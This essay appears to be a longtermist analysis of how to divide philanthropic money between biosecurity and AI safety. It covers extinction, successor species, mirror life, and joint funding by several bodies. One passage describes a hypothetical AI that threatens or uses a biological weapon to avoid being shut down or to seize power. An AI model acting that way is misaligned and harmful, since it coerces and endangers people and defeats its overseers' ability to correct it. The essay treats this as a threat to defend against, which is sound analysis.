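Shulman and Thornley itemise $320 billion of spending, of which about $300 billion would go to pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI. Coefficient Giving spends over five times as much on AI as on biosecurity. The two disagree less than they seem to, because monitoring a whole country's wastewater for new diseases costs far more than employing researchers, so the higher priority may not need the larger budget.

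If governments paid for all this, longtermist donors could leave much of biosecurity to them and spend more on AI. So far, governments have not paid for it all. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly 25% of the US health department's staff in 2025.

### The longtermist case for biosecurity

Hutchinson gives a reason to care about extinction even if it is not the worst outcome. Most attempts to change the distant future lose their effect, often within years. A law passed today will probably make no difference in a million years, but if humans die out next year, there will still be no humans then.

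Several readers questioned this. One pointed out that saving humanity now affects the distant future only if the risk of extinction later becomes very low and stays there. People who expect the risk to fall usually think settling many planets will make us safer, but that might preserve our laws and values too. Hutchinson had already accepted part of this, noting that saving humans now would have no lasting effect if they went extinct a few decades later.

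The possibility of a successor species weakens her argument in a similar way. If the descendants of chimpanzees did roughly what our descendants would have done, even the effects of human extinction would partly fade, though that might take a hundred million years.

Her argument also gives little reason to favour biosecurity over AI safety, since a takeover could be as permanent as extinction. She mentions two ways to focus on extinction: working on AI-enabled biological threats, and working on misaligned AI rather than on people misusing AI. Her argument does count against moving money from pandemics to problems whose effects might not last, such as a dictatorship that could fall.

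MacAskill's point in *What We Owe the Future* has a similar limit. He argued that even if another species had a 90% chance of replacing us, extinction would still be a very large loss. For a longtermist, a 10% chance of losing everything is enough to justify a great deal of work. But biosecurity compares poorly with AI. With r at 0.9 and k at 1, the pandemic in the first worked example causes a loss of 0.08, less than a tenth of the loss from the takeover.

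Mirror life is a better reason to keep funding biosecurity, because it could kill the potential successors too. The risk may also have been unusually cheap to reduce. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he had once put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1 or 2%, but lowered it to perhaps 0.25% after nearly all the scientists in the area agreed not to make them. These are one funder's guesses about organisms that do not exist, but if they are roughly right, a few years of meetings and papers cut the risk by most of a percentage point. Someone persuaded by the argument about successors could move money towards mirror life without reducing total biosecurity funding.

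Defences against disease might also make an AI takeover less likely. Snyder-Beattie and Wiblin discussed an AI that used, or threatened to use, a biological weapon to stop people from shutting it down. The AI would be in a strong position because it could not catch the disease. If people had respirators and clean air at work, the threat would be weaker and the AI would have less reason to make it, which military planners call deterrence by denial.

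This matters because preventing a takeover saves more than preventing an extinction-level pandemic. Suppose a stockpile cut the chance of such a pandemic by 0.01 percentage points and the chance of a takeover by 0.003 points. In the first worked example, the reduction in pandemic risk would be worth 0.0032 and the reduction in takeover risk 0.003, so the second effect would almost double the stockpile's value.

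An AI able to take over would probably have other weapons, and respirators would not protect anyone from one that took power by persuading people or running the economy. The 0.003 could therefore easily be too high.

### The case for giving biosecurity less

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that about 95% of longtermists should work on AI, because it was orders of magnitude more important than pandemics. The writer doubted that a pandemic could drive humanity extinct, because the last survivors would try very hard to stay alive. The writer also expected very capable AI before 2030, but did not expect diseases that could kill more than 90% of people until the second half of the century.

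A critic replied that this compared only the size of the two problems. If AI were 100 times as likely to cause a catastrophe but its risk were 10,000 times as hard to reduce, biosecurity would be the better choice. The writer answered that such large differences in tractability are rare. The critic also thought civilisation might never recover from a collapse, even if hundreds of millions survived.

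The writer was right that a gap of 10,000 would be surprising, but much smaller gaps matter when the risks are closer in size. Someone who accepts the biorisk experts' 1% for pandemics and Ord's 10% for AI needs tractability and neglect to make up a factor of about 11 to justify working on pandemics if no successor is possible, or 28 if one is likely. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.01% for pandemics instead needs a factor of more than a thousand, and should work on AI whether or not a successor is likely.

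Most pandemics would leave survivors, and if those survivors would recover, longtermists have a strong reason to spend less on pandemics. But the more convincing the case for survival and recovery is, the fewer pandemics the argument about successors applies to.

One of the writer's two dates has held up better than the other. Very capable AI before 2030 looks much more likely than it did in 2022. But the writer treated the two dates as independent, and if AI speeds up biology too, the most dangerous diseases may appear before the second half of the century.

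### Where the two causes overlap

Funders no longer treat the causes as separate. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving asked for proposals for new biosecurity projects (cwbakerlee, 2026, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*). Two of its reasons were that AI could make biological weapons easier to build and that AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. The team expected to give out more than $100 million in 2026, and had passed $150 million by September.

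OpenAI's foundation has a single programme, "A.I. resilience", that covers both safer models and preparation for biological threats, whether natural or AI-enabled. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across all its areas of work, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Britain has gone further and set up an AI Biosecurity Lab. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the government committed £100 million, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would each add £100 million in credits for their models. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that the lab is also meant to stop AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

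How much AI helps an attacker is still uncertain. In a trial that Transformer described in February 2026, 153 people without laboratory experience attempted biology tasks, some with an AI model and some with only the internet. Only 5 to 7% of either group completed the core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. But the model dated from mid-2025 and is now far behind the best ones. Over the previous year, AI companies had also become less confident that their newest models were safe from this kind of misuse.

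Most biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried less about beginners than about people who already have training. Someone with a doctorate in virology who held a grudge could use AI to work faster, but such people are rare. The United States produces nearly 10,000 new doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet biological attacks have hardly ever happened, so lack of knowledge may not be the main thing preventing them.

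Even if AI raises the risk, the best response may be ordinary biosecurity. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that the vast majority of useful measures "have nothing to do with AI". For example, companies that make DNA to order could check what their customers are buying, but in February 2026 US law did not require them to. No single measure will stop everybody, so RAND recommends several layers of protection, including limits on who can use the most dangerous tools, checks on orders for materials, and ways to detect misuse.

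AI safety budgets fund some of these layers and biosecurity budgets fund others, but they may prevent the same attack. Suppose a terrorist group wants to kill everyone. An AI company might train its model to refuse to help, and a DNA company might refuse to fill the group's order. If both safeguards failed and everyone died, with no AI left in control, chimpanzees would have the same chance of replacing us regardless of which safeguard had come closer to working. That chance is therefore no reason for a donor to move money from the DNA company's checks to the AI company's training.

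If an AI system planned the attack to take power, though, stopping the attack would prevent a takeover. The same check on DNA orders could then prevent the larger loss, even though a biosecurity budget paid for it.
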